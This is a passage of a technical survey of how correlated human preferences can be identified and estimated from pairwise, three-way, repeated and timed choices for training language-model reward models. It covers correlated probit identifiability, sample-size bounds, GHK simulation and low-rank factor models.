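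Aouad and colleagues justify using average utility with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights require a common unit for different people's utilities, and a developer has to assume that unit or look for evidence of it beyond people's choices.

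## Proofs about which data reveal correlated preferences

A developer using the correlated probit has to learn $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from recorded choices. These records are usually anonymous pairwise data, meaning choices between two options with no record of which choices came from the same person. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these data are never enough, however many people take part, and that choices among three options provide the missing information.

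### What anonymous pairs leave open

Their impossibility theorem covers any number of options $n \ge 3$. For any $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that satisfy the normalisation, infinitely many others also satisfy it and give the same probability $P(X_i > X_j)$ for every pair of options. In the simplest case, the means are equal and every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever $\Sigma$ is, so the choices carry no information about $\Sigma$.

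Counting shows that the problem is general. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each provides one number. The correlated probit has $n(n+1)/2 - 2$ free parameters, which is $n-2$ more than the number of pairs. With three options there are 3 numbers for 4 unknowns, with ten there are 45 for 53, and with a hundred there are 4,950 for 5,048.

When no two means are equal, the missing numbers describe the spacing of the means. By the pairwise formula, each distance $d_{ij}$ is the gap between two means divided by $\Phi^{-1}(p_{ij})$, so anyone who knew the means could calculate every distance, and then all of $\Sigma$. The data determine the order of the means but not their spacing, which takes $n-2$ numbers to specify because the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary.

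The proof makes small changes that no pairwise choice can detect. If two options have the same mean, they tie at any distance, so one can alter the distance between them and leave the others alone. If all the means differ, one can shift them slightly and change each distance in proportion to the new gap. A small enough change still gives a valid covariance matrix, because $\Sigma$ has rank $n-1$ and so has some room in every direction. (One case of the published proof lowers some covariances where it should raise them, but the slip is easy to correct.)

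The undetected differences can be large. Suppose people prefer $A$ to $B$ 60 percent of the time, $B$ to $C$ 60 percent, and $A$ to $C$ 69 percent. Let $A$ have a mean utility of 1 and $C$ a mean of 0. All three populations below match these pairwise percentages.

| Mean utility of $B$ | Correlation of $A$ and $B$ | $A$ chosen from all three | $B$ chosen | $C$ chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.94 | 57.7% | 36.7% | 5.6% |
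| 0.5 | −0.50 | 48.7% | 31.7% | 19.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 34.6% | 36.7% | 28.7% |

The pairwise data do not determine whether people who like $A$ tend to like $B$, or which option would be the most common first choice. The most common first choice is $A$ in the first two populations and $B$ in the third.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues conclude that pairwise data are "fundamentally unable to account for correlations". That is right when the options tie, but otherwise it is stronger than what the theorem proves. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, which can greatly narrow the possibilities. In the earlier example where $A$ beat $B$ 84 percent of the time, $B$ beat $C$ 54 percent and $A$ beat $C$ 58 percent, the distance from $A$ to $B$ must be between 9 and 11 percent of the distance from $A$ to $C$. In the table above, it can be anywhere from 50 to 150 percent of that distance.

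### Adding choices among three options

Best-of-three data record which of three offered options a person chose. Together with pairwise data, they give the probability of every ranking of the three. People who prefer $j$ to $k$ either put $j$ first or put $i$ above it, so

$$P(X_i > X_j > X_k) = P(X_j > X_k) - P(j \mid \{i,j,k\}).$$

The abstract mentions only best-of-three data, but the proof needs both terms on the right-hand side. With three options, best-of-three choices alone provide two independent numbers for four unknowns. The three pairs bring the total to five, leaving one to test the model. With four options, the triples alone provide eight numbers for eight unknowns, but the theorem doesn't establish whether these are enough. A developer can collect both kinds of data at once by asking people to rank three answers.

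The proof for three options uses the earlier picture of a population as a cloud of points in a plane. Three lines, one for each pair of options, cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The centre of the cloud depends on $\mu$ and its shape on $\Sigma$. Stretching the plane until the cloud is round changes the angles between the lines, so the unknowns become those angles and the position of the centre.

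The pairwise probabilities give the distance from the centre to each line. If a share $p$ of people lies on one side of a line, the centre's signed distance from the line is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is negative if the centre is on the other side.

We can find the angle between two lines from the probability of the wedge that lies across both of them from the centre. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of one or more slices, so we can calculate it from the data. If the wedge widens while the centre stays at the same distance from each line, the wedge takes in more people along its edge, and the centre also moves towards it. Both effects raise the probability, so only one angle can match the data.

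The angles then give the distances between options. The three options can be drawn as the corners of a triangle with sides $d_{12}$, $d_{13}$ and $d_{23}$. The wedge of people who rank option $i$ first has an angle of 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle at corner $i$. Two angles determine the triangle's shape, and the normalisation sets its size.

In the first population in the table, given the pairwise figures, $A$'s share of 57.7 percent implies an angle of 21.8 degrees at corner $A$, and $C$'s share of 5.6 percent implies 120 degrees at corner $C$. That leaves 38.2 degrees at $B$. By the law of sines, the distances from $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $A$ to $C$ are in the ratio 2.8 to 1.2 to 2. Multiplying each distance by $\Phi^{-1}$ of the matching pairwise probability gives the gaps between means. These gaps put $B$'s mean 30 percent of the way from $C$'s to $A$'s.

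When the means are equal, the calculation needs only one line. The angle at corner $i$, in degrees, is

$$180 - 360 \times P(i \mid \{i,j,k\}).$$

In the earlier example of a car and two buses with a correlation of 0.8, the car got 42.8 percent of choices and each bus got 28.6 percent. The angles are therefore 26 degrees at the car and 77 degrees at each bus, so the distance between the buses is 0.45 times the distance from either bus to the car. Pairwise choices could not have revealed this, because the two options in every pair were equally likely to be chosen.

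### From triples to the whole matrix

Each triple gives its three distances only up to an unknown scale. To put two triples on the same scale, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a pair that belongs to both. For example, the triples $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,4\}$ both contain the distance from option 1 to option 2, which must have the same value in each. Repeating this step puts all the triples on one scale. The triples that contain option 1 are enough, because together they include every pair. For ten options, that is 36 of the 120 triples.

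Once all the distances are on one scale, the normalisation gives the covariance matrix directly:

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \frac12\left(\frac1n\sum_k d_{ik}^2 + \frac1n\sum_k d_{jk}^2 - d_{ij}^2 - \frac1{n^2}\sum_{k,l} d_{kl}^2\right).$$

The gaps between means follow from the distances and the pairwise probabilities, as before.

This argument assumes that a researcher can offer people any three options together, as one can with sushi or films. That assumption is a problem for language models, where an option is a prompt together with a response, because nobody asks annotators to compare a blunt answer about a job offer with a gentle answer about a divorce. If every choice set contains answers to a single prompt, each set's choice probabilities depend only on the joint distribution of utilities for those answers. The covariances between the utilities of answers to different prompts therefore have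 no effect on anonymous choices, however many answers people see at a time.

Anonymous best-of-three data could therefore show that two blunt answers to one request appeal to the same people, but not that people who like a blunt answer to one request also like a blunt answer to another. The second kind of correlation would help a developer most, but detecting it requires something that connects the prompts, such as a record of who made each choice or a description of all the answers in the same terms.

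### Tastes over known features

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about pairs and triples, using a mixed logit that describes all answers by the same features. A vector $\psi(x,y)$ lists known features of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, such as its relevance, informativeness and style. Each person has a vector $\beta$ of weights, scores the answer $\beta^\top\psi(x,y)$, and chooses by the logit formula. The weights have an unknown density $f$ across the population.

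Pairwise choices do not determine $f$ if each person chooses only once, even with an unlimited number of people. Suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$. Whatever share of the first half prefers one answer, the same share of the second half prefers the other, so every pair splits evenly. This happens for any $\beta$, and it would also happen if nobody cared about any of the features. In general, people with opposite weights cancel out, so pairwise data show only how much one group outnumbers the other.

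Choices among three answers can distinguish opposing preferences about length from indifference, even when choices between two answers cannot. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have lengths of −1, 0 and 1, and half the population has a weight of 2 on length while the other half has a weight of −2. Each pair splits evenly. When people choose from all three, the short and long answers get 44 percent each and the medium one gets 12 percent. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third.

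The positive theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, says that the choice probabilities determine $f$ under four conditions:

- Each choice set has at least three options.
- The features vary freely over a range that includes the point where they are all zero.
- People's weights are independent of the answers they see.
- The moments of $f$ are finite and do not grow too fast, which holds for normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

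The second derivative of an option's logit probability $p$ with respect to its score shows why having three options matters. It equals $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero for two evenly matched options, where $p$ is one half, but $2/27$ for three, where $p$ is one third. With three options, the effects of small changes in the features therefore depend on the average of $\beta\beta^\top$, and hence on how much people's weights vary. With two options, the effects depend only on odd powers of $\beta$, which cancel for people with opposite weights.

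This theorem improves on the one for the correlated probit by allowing any distribution of tastes that satisfies the moment condition, including one with separate camps. It also lets researchers who learn from one set of prompts how much people differ in their taste for bluntness predict correlations on prompts that nobody has judged yet. But it requires known features, scores that are linear in them, and logistic errors. Chidambaram and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards as an open question, and a neural reward model is not linear in any features that a researcher could list in advance.

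The "necessity of ternary preferences" (three-way choices) in the paper's subtitle holds only if each person chooses once and nothing else restricts the distribution of tastes.

### Several choices by one person

If a person's utilities are stable, two pairwise choices can replace one three-way choice. Someone who picks $i$ over $j$, and on another occasion picks $i$ over $k$, would also pick $i$ from all three. The share of people who do both therefore equals $P(i \mid \{i,j,k\})$, and the proof for triples applies even if nobody sees three options at once. The only extra requirement is that the data show the same person made both choices.

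The two choices don't need to have an option in common, so this also works for different prompts. Suppose a person chooses between $i$ and $j$ on one prompt and between $k$ and $l$ on another. The share of people who choose $i$ and then $k$ always rises with the correlation $r$ between $X_i - X_j$ and $X_k - X_l$, so there is only one value of $r$ that fits. When both pairs tie, the earlier formula for agreement can be reversed to give

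$$r = \sin\big(\pi(P(\text{agreement}) - \tfrac12)\big).$$

If 80 percent of people make the same kind of choice on both prompts, whether blunt or gentle, then $r$ is 0.81. Two choices from each of many people are enough in principle to reveal the correlations, but every combination of pairs has to appear in the data unless the model restricts $\Sigma$.

Psychologists have used such records for decades. Tsai and Böckenholt point out in *Two-level linear paired comparison models* that paired comparisons contain information about how individuals differ as well as about average differences between items.

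Learning one person's exact tastes is harder. In the linear model of Chidambaram and colleagues, the log odds of a person's choice between two answers equal $\beta^\top$ times the difference in the answers' features, where $\beta$ contains the person's weights. Each pair of answers gives one linear equation in $\beta$, so $\beta$ can be found once there are as many independent pairs as features. But this requires knowing the person's choice probability on each pair, which would mean asking about the same pair many times. Chidambaram and colleagues consider the approach impractical for realistic reward models, which have a very large number of features. Their objection applies much less to estimating correlations across a population, which doesn't require knowing any individual's weights.

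If a person's utilities are stable, that person never changes an answer and never prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. People do both of these things, and researchers commonly add a fresh random error to each comparison to allow for this. These errors weaken the correlation between choices, so a low correlation could mean either that two tastes are unrelated or that people answered carelessly. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by asking the same question twice.

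### Repeated questions and abstentions

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what repeated questions reveal without assuming a particular distribution of utilities. They take one question at a time. For each person, let $m$ be the probability of preferring the first answer minus the probability of preferring the second. Let $\bar m$ and $V$ be the mean and variance of $m$ over the population. They call $V$ persistent disagreement. A person may also have no preference, and $a$ is the average probability of this. They assume that people without a preference pick at random when forced to choose.

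Anonymous forced choices then reveal $\bar m$ and nothing else, since the share choosing the first answer is $(1+\bar m)/2$. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

$$0 \le a \le 1-|\bar m|, \qquad 0 \le V \le 1-a-\bar m^2.$$

An even split could come from people who all waver between the answers ($V=0$, $a=0$), from two firm camps ($V=1$, $a=0$), or from people who have no preference but had to pick something ($V=0$, $a=1$). With a 70 percent majority, $V$ can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. The three cases call for different responses from a developer. Averaging over more people makes sense if everyone wavers, but two firm camps may each need a different answer.

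Asking the same person twice identifies $V$. If we score each response $+1$ for the first answer and $-1$ for the second, the covariance between a person's two responses is $V$. An equivalent rule, which is easier to use, is that $V/2$ equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. For example, if a question splits people evenly, two different people disagree half the time. If people change their answer 10 percent of the time when asked again, then $V/2$ is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, so $V$ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1.

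This result assumes that a person's two responses are independent given that person's underlying tastes. If people repeated their first response to be consistent, the disagreement would look more persistent than it is.

$V$ also measures how much choices reflect stable tastes rather than fresh errors. It reaches its maximum, $1-\bar m^2$, if all utilities are stable, and is zero if everyone has the same scores and only errors differ.

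However, repeated questions do not reveal the covariances between options. Two populations can have the same $V$ on every question even if the same people are always in the minority in one population and each question has an unrelated minority in the other. Distinguishing them requires comparing the same person's answers to different questions.

Measuring the third quantity, $a$, requires an abstain option. Saravanan and colleagues show that the share who abstain gives $a$ directly, while the difference between the other two shares gives $\bar m$. Abstentions alone do not identify $V$, so a researcher needs both repeated questions and an abstain option to learn all three.

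In the correlated probit, abstentions could reveal more, given one extra assumption. Suppose everyone abstains whenever the two utilities differ by less than some amount $c$, the same for every person and pair. If a share $q_i$ chooses $i$ and a share $q_j$ chooses $j$, then

$$d_{ij} = \frac{-2c}{\Phi^{-1}(q_i)+\Phi^{-1}(q_j)}.$$

For example, suppose one pair splits 40 to 40 with 20 percent abstaining, and another splits 20 to 20 with 60 percent abstaining. The options in the first pair are 3.3 times as far apart as those in the second, although a forced choice would split evenly in both cases. Once all the distances are on one scale, the formula for joining triples gives $\Sigma$. But a single value of $c$ is implausible, because some people abstain readily and others rarely do.

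### Response times

How long people take to choose also indicates how strongly they feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to learn a population's average preference from one anonymous choice per person. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. A person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average speed $u$ equal to the difference in utility between the two options. The person chooses one option when the evidence reaches $b$ and the other when it reaches $-b$.

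If we ignore the time taken, the first option wins with probability $\sigma(2bu)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The average time is $(b/u)\tanh(bu)$, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. With $b = 1$, an indifferent person takes 1 unit of time on average, while someone with $u = 2$ or $u = -2$ takes 0.48. A population split evenly between $u = 2$ and $u = -2$ therefore decides about twice as fast as an indifferent one, though both choose each option half the time.

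Echenique and colleagues derive a weight $w_b(t)$ for each response time $t$. They score each choice $z$ as $+1$ or $-1$, multiply it by its weight, and average over the population. The result equals the average of $u$ on average, whatever the distribution of preferences. This method needs to know $b$, which they estimate from the fastest responses by using the fact that

$$\frac{-\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda T}\big]}{\sqrt{2\lambda}} \to b \quad \text{as } \lambda \to \infty,$$

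where $T$ is the response time. If utilities are linear in known features, a regression of the weighted choices on the differences in features then recovers the population's average taste weights.

A test of the response-time method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the weights fitted separately to each person's choices. With anonymous samples of 5,000 choices, the direction of the Bradley-Terry estimate was about 6.5 degrees from the target, and that of the response-time estimate was about 3.6 degrees. The improvement was small because the Bradley-Terry estimate was already close.

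The method aims at average preferences and does not estimate covariances. In principle the same data contain them. For a person with utility difference $u$, the joint density of the choice $z$ and the time $t$ is proportional to

$$e^{buz - u^2t/2}$$

times a factor that does not depend on $u$. Averaged over the population and observed at every $t$, this determines the full distribution of $u$ for the pair, including its variance. The variances for all pairs then give the distances and hence $\Sigma$. But recovering a whole distribution in this way is very sensitive to small errors in the data, so it would probably need far larger samples than recovering an average.

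These results all depend on $b$ being the same for everyone, because a cautious person with strong preferences can take as long as a hasty person with weak ones. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss adjustments for varying caution and for time that people spend on things other than deciding. The second adjustment would matter a good deal when people compare language models' answers, because reading two long answers can take much longer than choosing between them.

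### Pairs with known features

Ordinary anonymous pairs can sometimes reveal correlated tastes if a model restricts how utilities depend on features. In the earlier example of four pieces of advice that differed in quality and tone, the good blunt answer beat the poor blunt one 80 percent of the time but the poor gentle one only 60 percent of the time. If we know that the gap in average utility between good and poor answers does not depend on tone, the pairwise formula implies that the second pair is 3.3 times as far apart as the first, so people must differ in their taste for tone. Tone has no effect on average utility in this example, but we can still detect the variation in taste because it shrinks the majority for the better answer.

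In general, suppose each person's weights $\beta$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar\beta$ and covariance matrix $W$, and each comparison also includes an independent normal error with a variance of 1. For two answers whose features differ by $\Delta$, the probability of preferring the first is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar\beta^\top\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\Delta^\top W\Delta}}\right).$$

Pairs with small differences reveal $\bar\beta$, because the second term under the root is then negligible. Pairs with larger differences reveal $\Delta^\top W\Delta$ when $\bar\beta^\top\Delta$ is not zero, and enough different values of $\Delta$ determine the whole of $W$. If $\bar\beta$ is zero, every pair ties and $W$ has no effect.

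Suppose length is the only feature and its mean weight is 0.5. If everyone has this weight, 69 percent prefer the longer answer when the difference in length is 1, and 98 percent when it is 4. If the weights vary across people with a standard deviation of 1, the figures are 64 and 69 percent. The majority then levels off at 69 percent, the share of people with a positive weight on length, because a greater difference in length does not make people who prefer short answers choose the longer one.

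This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, by which other values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ fit the same pairwise probabilities, because in general those values cannot arise from tastes over the given features. In the unrestricted model, each new option adds one more unknown than it adds pairwise probabilities, so adding options never provides enough data to determine the unknowns. With $K$ features, the unknowns remain $K$ means and $K(K+1)/2$ covariances, however many answers people compare. Bunch includes all of these among the parameters that a probit with varying tastes can estimate, and the count applies even when each choice set has two options. Features also constrain how the average utilities of different answers relate to each other, and pairwise data alone could not determine the spacing of these averages in the unrestricted model.

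The conclusion depends heavily on the normal distribution. In the example with length, 69 percent of people like longer answers and 31 percent like shorter ones. We can replace the people who like shorter answers, and an equal number with exactly opposite weights, with people who don't care about length. This leaves 38 percent who like longer answers and 62 percent who are indifferent. The pairwise probabilities stay the same at every difference in length, because people with opposite weights cancel out. Assuming normality rules out this second population. A developer who fitted $W$ to pairwise data would therefore report that nearly a third of users want shorter answers, when there might be none.

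### Earlier results on identification

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues write that no identifiability results existed before theirs, even ones that ignore sample size, but this is wrong as a general statement about the correlated probit.

Their appendix cites Bunch only for ways of normalising the model, but Bunch's 1991 paper is about which parameters data can identify. It shows how to check whether a proposed normalisation matches each possible covariance matrix of utility differences to a single set of parameters. Bunch credits Albright, Lerman and Manski with counting the free parameters in 1977 and notes an overlap with Dansie's 1985 work. Bunch treats the covariance matrix of the differences as something that researchers can observe. The proof with slices and triples adds the remaining step by showing that choice probabilities determine that matrix.

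Psychologists had studied the same questions for Thurstone's model, which is the correlated probit under another name. In *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, Tsai (2000) describes it as well known that paired comparisons do not uniquely determine the model's parameters in two special cases. In Case III, the utilities are uncorrelated but can have different variances. In Case V, they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For rankings, Tsai groups interchangeable covariance matrices into equivalence classes and fully characterizes these classes for both cases.

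Tsai's *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* extends the approach to people who each make several comparisons. *Identifiability of polychoric models with latent elliptical distributions* later used this approach to find the fewest constraints that make a related family of models identifiable. In *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt explain how to use standard statistical software to fit versions of these models whose covariance matrix is either unrestricted or built from a few common factors. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite none of this psychometric work.

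Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise and three-way choice frequencies determine every mean and covariance without the help of features. Bunch's analysis and Tsai's two special cases do not prove this. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also bound the number of rankings needed to estimate the parameters to a given accuracy.

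## Estimating a correlated probit: samples and computation

The finite-sample theorem of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assumes that a researcher can choose any sets of three options and ask people to rank them. It shows that

$$N = C\,\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\gamma^{-24}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\log^6\frac{n}{\gamma\varepsilon}$$

rankings are enough, where $C$ is a constant that the paper does not calculate. From this many rankings, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial estimates every entry of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The error $\varepsilon$ is on the normalised scale, where the average variance is 1.

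The number $\gamma$ comes from an assumption called observability, under which each of the six possible rankings of any three options has probability at least $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ is at most one sixth. The assumption excludes options so bad that nobody ever ranks them first, because we could not tell from the data how bad they are.

### What rare rankings do to the guarantee

Halving $\gamma$ multiplies the required number of rankings by about 17 million. Even when all six rankings are equally common, $\gamma^{-24}$ is about $5 \times 10^{18}$. For 100 options and an error of 0.05, the sixth power of the logarithm multiplies this by about another 690,000.

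People rarely rank a third option between two near-duplicates. The table uses the earlier example of a car and two buses with equal means. Because the means are equal, the triangle's angle at the car is 180 degrees times the share of people who rank the car between the buses. This angle determines how close the buses are to each other relative to the car. The last column gives the number of rankings needed to estimate it with a standard error of 10 percent, if the researcher already knows that the means are equal.

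| Correlation between the buses | Rarest ranking | $\gamma^{-24}$ | Rankings needed for the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | $5 \times 10^{18}$ | 200 |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | 330 |
| 0.8 | 7.2% | $3 \times 10^{27}$ | 600 |
| 0.99 | 1.6% | $1 \times 10^{43}$ | 3,000 |

In this example, the actual requirement grows roughly in proportion to $1/\gamma$. The exponent of 24 is therefore probably an artifact of the proof, and the formula is unsuitable for planning a study.

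The number of rankings in the proof includes a factor of $\gamma^{-20}$ for a single triple and another factor of $\gamma^{-4}$ for joining the triples. The second factor arises because each triple gives distances with a percentage error. The average variance is 1, but observability allows a single option's variance to be as large as about $1/\gamma^2$, ignoring logarithms. The percentage error must therefore shrink in proportion to $\gamma^2$ to keep the absolute error below $\varepsilon$, and the number of rankings grows with the inverse square of the percentage error.

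With 100 options, the algorithm uses fewer than 10,000 of the 161,700 triples. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues choose them so that a short chain of triples connects any two distances, because errors build up along a chain. The length of their chains grows with the logarithm of $n$. Using the triples that contain option 1 would work better, since there are only 4,851 of them for 100 options and no chain needs more than three triples.

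### Every pair must appear together

The lower bound compares two populations that are hard to tell apart. In the first, all utilities are independent, with equal means and variances. The second is the same except that one pair of options has a covariance of $\varepsilon$. Both are then normalised in the usual way. A choice set that leaves out one or both of those options can't help distinguish the populations, because its choice probabilities are the same in both. A set that contains both options gives very little information, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its choice distributions in the two populations is at most $\varepsilon^2$.

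It follows that if the two options appear together in no more than

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

choices, any method will be wrong by at least $\varepsilon/4$ with probability at least $\delta$ in one of the two populations. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, this comes to about 300 choices for every pair. A set of three options covers three pairs, so 100 options need at least 490,000 rankings and 10,000 options need about 5 billion.

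Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call their estimator near-optimal because the upper and lower bounds both grow like $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. That is correct if $\gamma$ stays fixed. The lower bound does not involve $\gamma$, because in both of its populations all six rankings of any triple are almost equally common, so it does not settle how many more samples are needed when some rankings are rare.

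The proof bounds what a choice can reveal by what the utilities themselves would reveal, so the figure of 300 would hold even if people could report their exact utilities for the options in front of them. The $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ scaling is typical of estimating on the order of $n^2$ covariances separately. By the same argument, larger sets can reduce the number of samples needed, since a ranking of ten options covers 45 pairs.

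### Why the logit is easier to fit

Under the logit, the log-likelihood of choosing $i$ from $R$ is

$$s_i - \log\sum_{j\in R} e^{s_j}.$$

The first term is linear in the scores and the second is a convex function with a minus sign, so the expression is concave. Any peak an algorithm finds by moving uphill is therefore the highest one. Each step needs only the difference between the observed choices and the predicted probabilities. A computer gets these probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. When a neural network computes the scores, the likelihood is no longer concave in the network's parameters, but the probabilities are just as easy to compute from the scores.

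With $m$ options, a probit choice probability is an $(m-1)$-dimensional integral of a normal density over the region where one option has the highest utility. The likelihood is concave in the means if $\Sigma$ is known, but Ding, Imbens and colleagues (2024), in *Computationally Efficient Estimation of Large Probit Models*, point out that it is not concave in $\Sigma$ or its inverse. A fit can therefore stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

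The dimension of the integral for a choice probability depends on the number of options in the choice set, not on how many the model covers. A choice between two answers needs only a one-dimensional normal integral, and a choice among three needs a two-dimensional one, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues compute on a coarse grid. Using the fitted model to personalise can involve harder integrals. Predicting a person's next choice from twenty earlier ones takes the ratio of a 21-dimensional integral to a 20-dimensional one. When the record is only a ranking of four options, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues draw utilities from the fitted model and keep the draws that match the ranking. If all rankings are equally likely, one draw in 24 matches, but for twenty independent choices with even odds, only about one in a million would.

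### The GHK simulator

The standard method for such integrals is the GHK simulator, named after John Geweke, Vassilis Hajivassiliou and Michael Keane. To find the probability that a person chooses option $i$, it starts with the differences between $X_i$ and each rival's utility, all of which must be positive. Let $m$ be the vector of their means. The Cholesky decomposition writes their covariance matrix as $LL^\top$, where $L$ has zeros above the diagonal, so the differences are $m + L\eta$ for independent standard normal variables $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$. The simulator then takes the rivals one at a time:

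1. The first difference depends only on $\eta_1$. Calculate the probability that it is positive, which is $\Phi(m_1/L_{11})$.
2. Draw a value of $\eta_1$ from the part of the normal curve that makes it positive.
3. With $\eta_1$ fixed, the second difference depends only on $\eta_2$. Calculate the probability that it is positive, $\Phi\big((m_2 + L_{21}\eta_1)/L_{22}\big)$, and draw $\eta_2$ in the same way.
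4. Continue to the last rival, and multiply the probabilities together.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the products.

For the car against two buses with a correlation of 0.8, the two differences have a correlation of 0.9. After scaling each to a variance of 1, $L_{11}=1$, $L_{21}=0.9$ and $L_{22}=0.436$. The first probability is always 0.5. A draw of $\eta_1 = 0.2$ gives a second probability of 0.66 and a product of 0.33, while a draw of 1 gives a second probability of 0.98 and a product of 0.49. Over many draws, the average product approaches the exact probability, 0.428.

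A simpler simulation would draw all the utilities and count how often the car wins. But the count jumps as the parameters change, and it can be zero for an unpopular option, which makes the log-likelihood infinite. The GHK average changes smoothly and is always positive.

Ridgway (2014), in *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension*, shows that the method can fail when there are many rivals. The estimate is correct on average, but for at least one kind of covariance matrix its relative variance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most estimates are then too low, and a few are far too high. Ridgway saw this skew from about 50 dimensions upwards. Taking the most restrictive conditions first and replacing unpromising draws partway through with copies of better ones both reduce the problem.

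### From ten options to a hundred

Ding and colleagues write that simulation and Bayesian methods have mostly handled fewer than ten options. Their method handles more than a hundred by avoiding simulation. It alternates between two steps. The first uses the current $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to estimate the mean and covariance of each person's utilities, given what that person chose. The exact distribution of these utilities is a normal truncated to a region, and expectation propagation approximates it with an ordinary normal. The second step updates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to fit these means and covariances.

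The second step is fast because of how Ding and colleagues set the scale. Instead of fixing one variance, they fix the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}$ at $m$, the number of rows in $\Sigma$. If $\hat S$ is the covariance matrix from the first step, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, the update is $\hat S - yI$, where $y$ is below every eigenvalue and solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{1}{\lambda_i - y} = m.$$

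The search is then for one number instead of a whole matrix. This adds an approximation error that more computing time does not reduce, unlike simulation error, which shrinks with more draws.

Sample size was also a limit. In the simulations, 2,000 choices seemed too few for more than 50 options, even though the test was easy. Every pair of options had the same correlation, 0.5. A correlation that all pairs share has no effect on choices, so this population behaves exactly like one with independent utilities.

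Cherapanamjeri and colleagues say that methods of this kind cannot recover correlations properly, citing their theorem about pairs. That theorem does not cover the data Ding and colleagues use, in which people choose from large sets and features such as price vary from one choice to the next. Ding and colleagues' main application uses 9,856 hotel searches on Expedia, in each of which a person can book from one of 25 list positions or book nothing. The options are the positions rather than particular hotels, so every search adds information about the same 25 utilities.

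### Prompts and responses as options

Options rarely repeat in a language model's data because each one is a particular response to a particular prompt. Even a modest dataset of 2,500 prompts with four responses each has 10,000 options, so a full $\Sigma$ has about 50 million free entries. Developers who train networks with billions of parameters can easily store these entries, but the model provides no way to use evidence about one entry to estimate most of the others.

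Only 15,000 of the 50 million pairs consist of two responses to the same prompt, and anonymous rankings cannot be used to estimate the covariances of the other pairs. If each of the 15,000 pairs had to appear in 300 rankings, even these would require about 1.5 million rankings, or 600 per prompt. $\Sigma$ would also have no entries for any new response from the language model.

A low-rank model reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that a few shared tastes produce all the correlations:

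$$X_i = \mu_i + v_i^\top f + \sigma\eta_i.$$

Here $f$ is a vector of $k$ independent standard normal variables that describes a person, $v_i$ holds option $i$'s loadings on these factors, and $\eta_i$ is independent noise. If the factors were bluntness and length, $v_i$ would record how blunt and how long the response is. One version estimates $v_i$ separately for each response. Another calculates $\mu_i = w^\top e_i$ and $v_i = B^\top e_i$ from an embedding $e_i$, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The vector $w$ and the matrix $B$ are the same for all responses.

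| Model | Free parameters, 100 options | Free parameters, 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with separate scores | 99 | 9,999 |
| Correlated probit, full $\Sigma$ | 5,048 | 50,004,998 |
| Eight factors, separate loadings | 863 | 89,963 |
| Eight factors, embeddings of 1,024 numbers | 9,188 | 9,188 |

The embedding version doesn't reduce the number of parameters when there are 100 options, and it has more parameters than the choices could determine. With 10,000 options, it has fewer parameters than Bradley-Terry with a separate score for each response, and it also makes predictions for new responses.

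Low rank also makes the integrals easier. For a given $f$, the utilities are independent, so a program can calculate each choice probability with a one-dimensional integral and then average over $f$. Train, in *Simulation Methods for Probit and Related Models Based on Convenient Error Partitioning*, describes a simulator for covariances that arise from shared components of this kind. Cotton (2026), in *Scalable Inversion of Contests with Correlated Performances, Including Softmax and Multinomial Probit*, adds a shortcut. The probability that all options stay below a given utility is a product with one factor per option, so Cotton calculates the product once and divides out each option in turn instead of recalculating it for every option.

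With one shared factor, Cotton's method computes the choice probabilities of all options in a set of a million in 29 seconds on a laptop. GHK with 1,000 draws took 51 seconds for a set of 1,000, and its time grew roughly like $n^{2.8}$. Cotton's method is practical only for a small number of factors, because a grid with 15 points per factor has 3,375 points for three factors and 759,375 for five. It can find the means that match a set of choice probabilities, but it takes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as given rather than estimating it from data.

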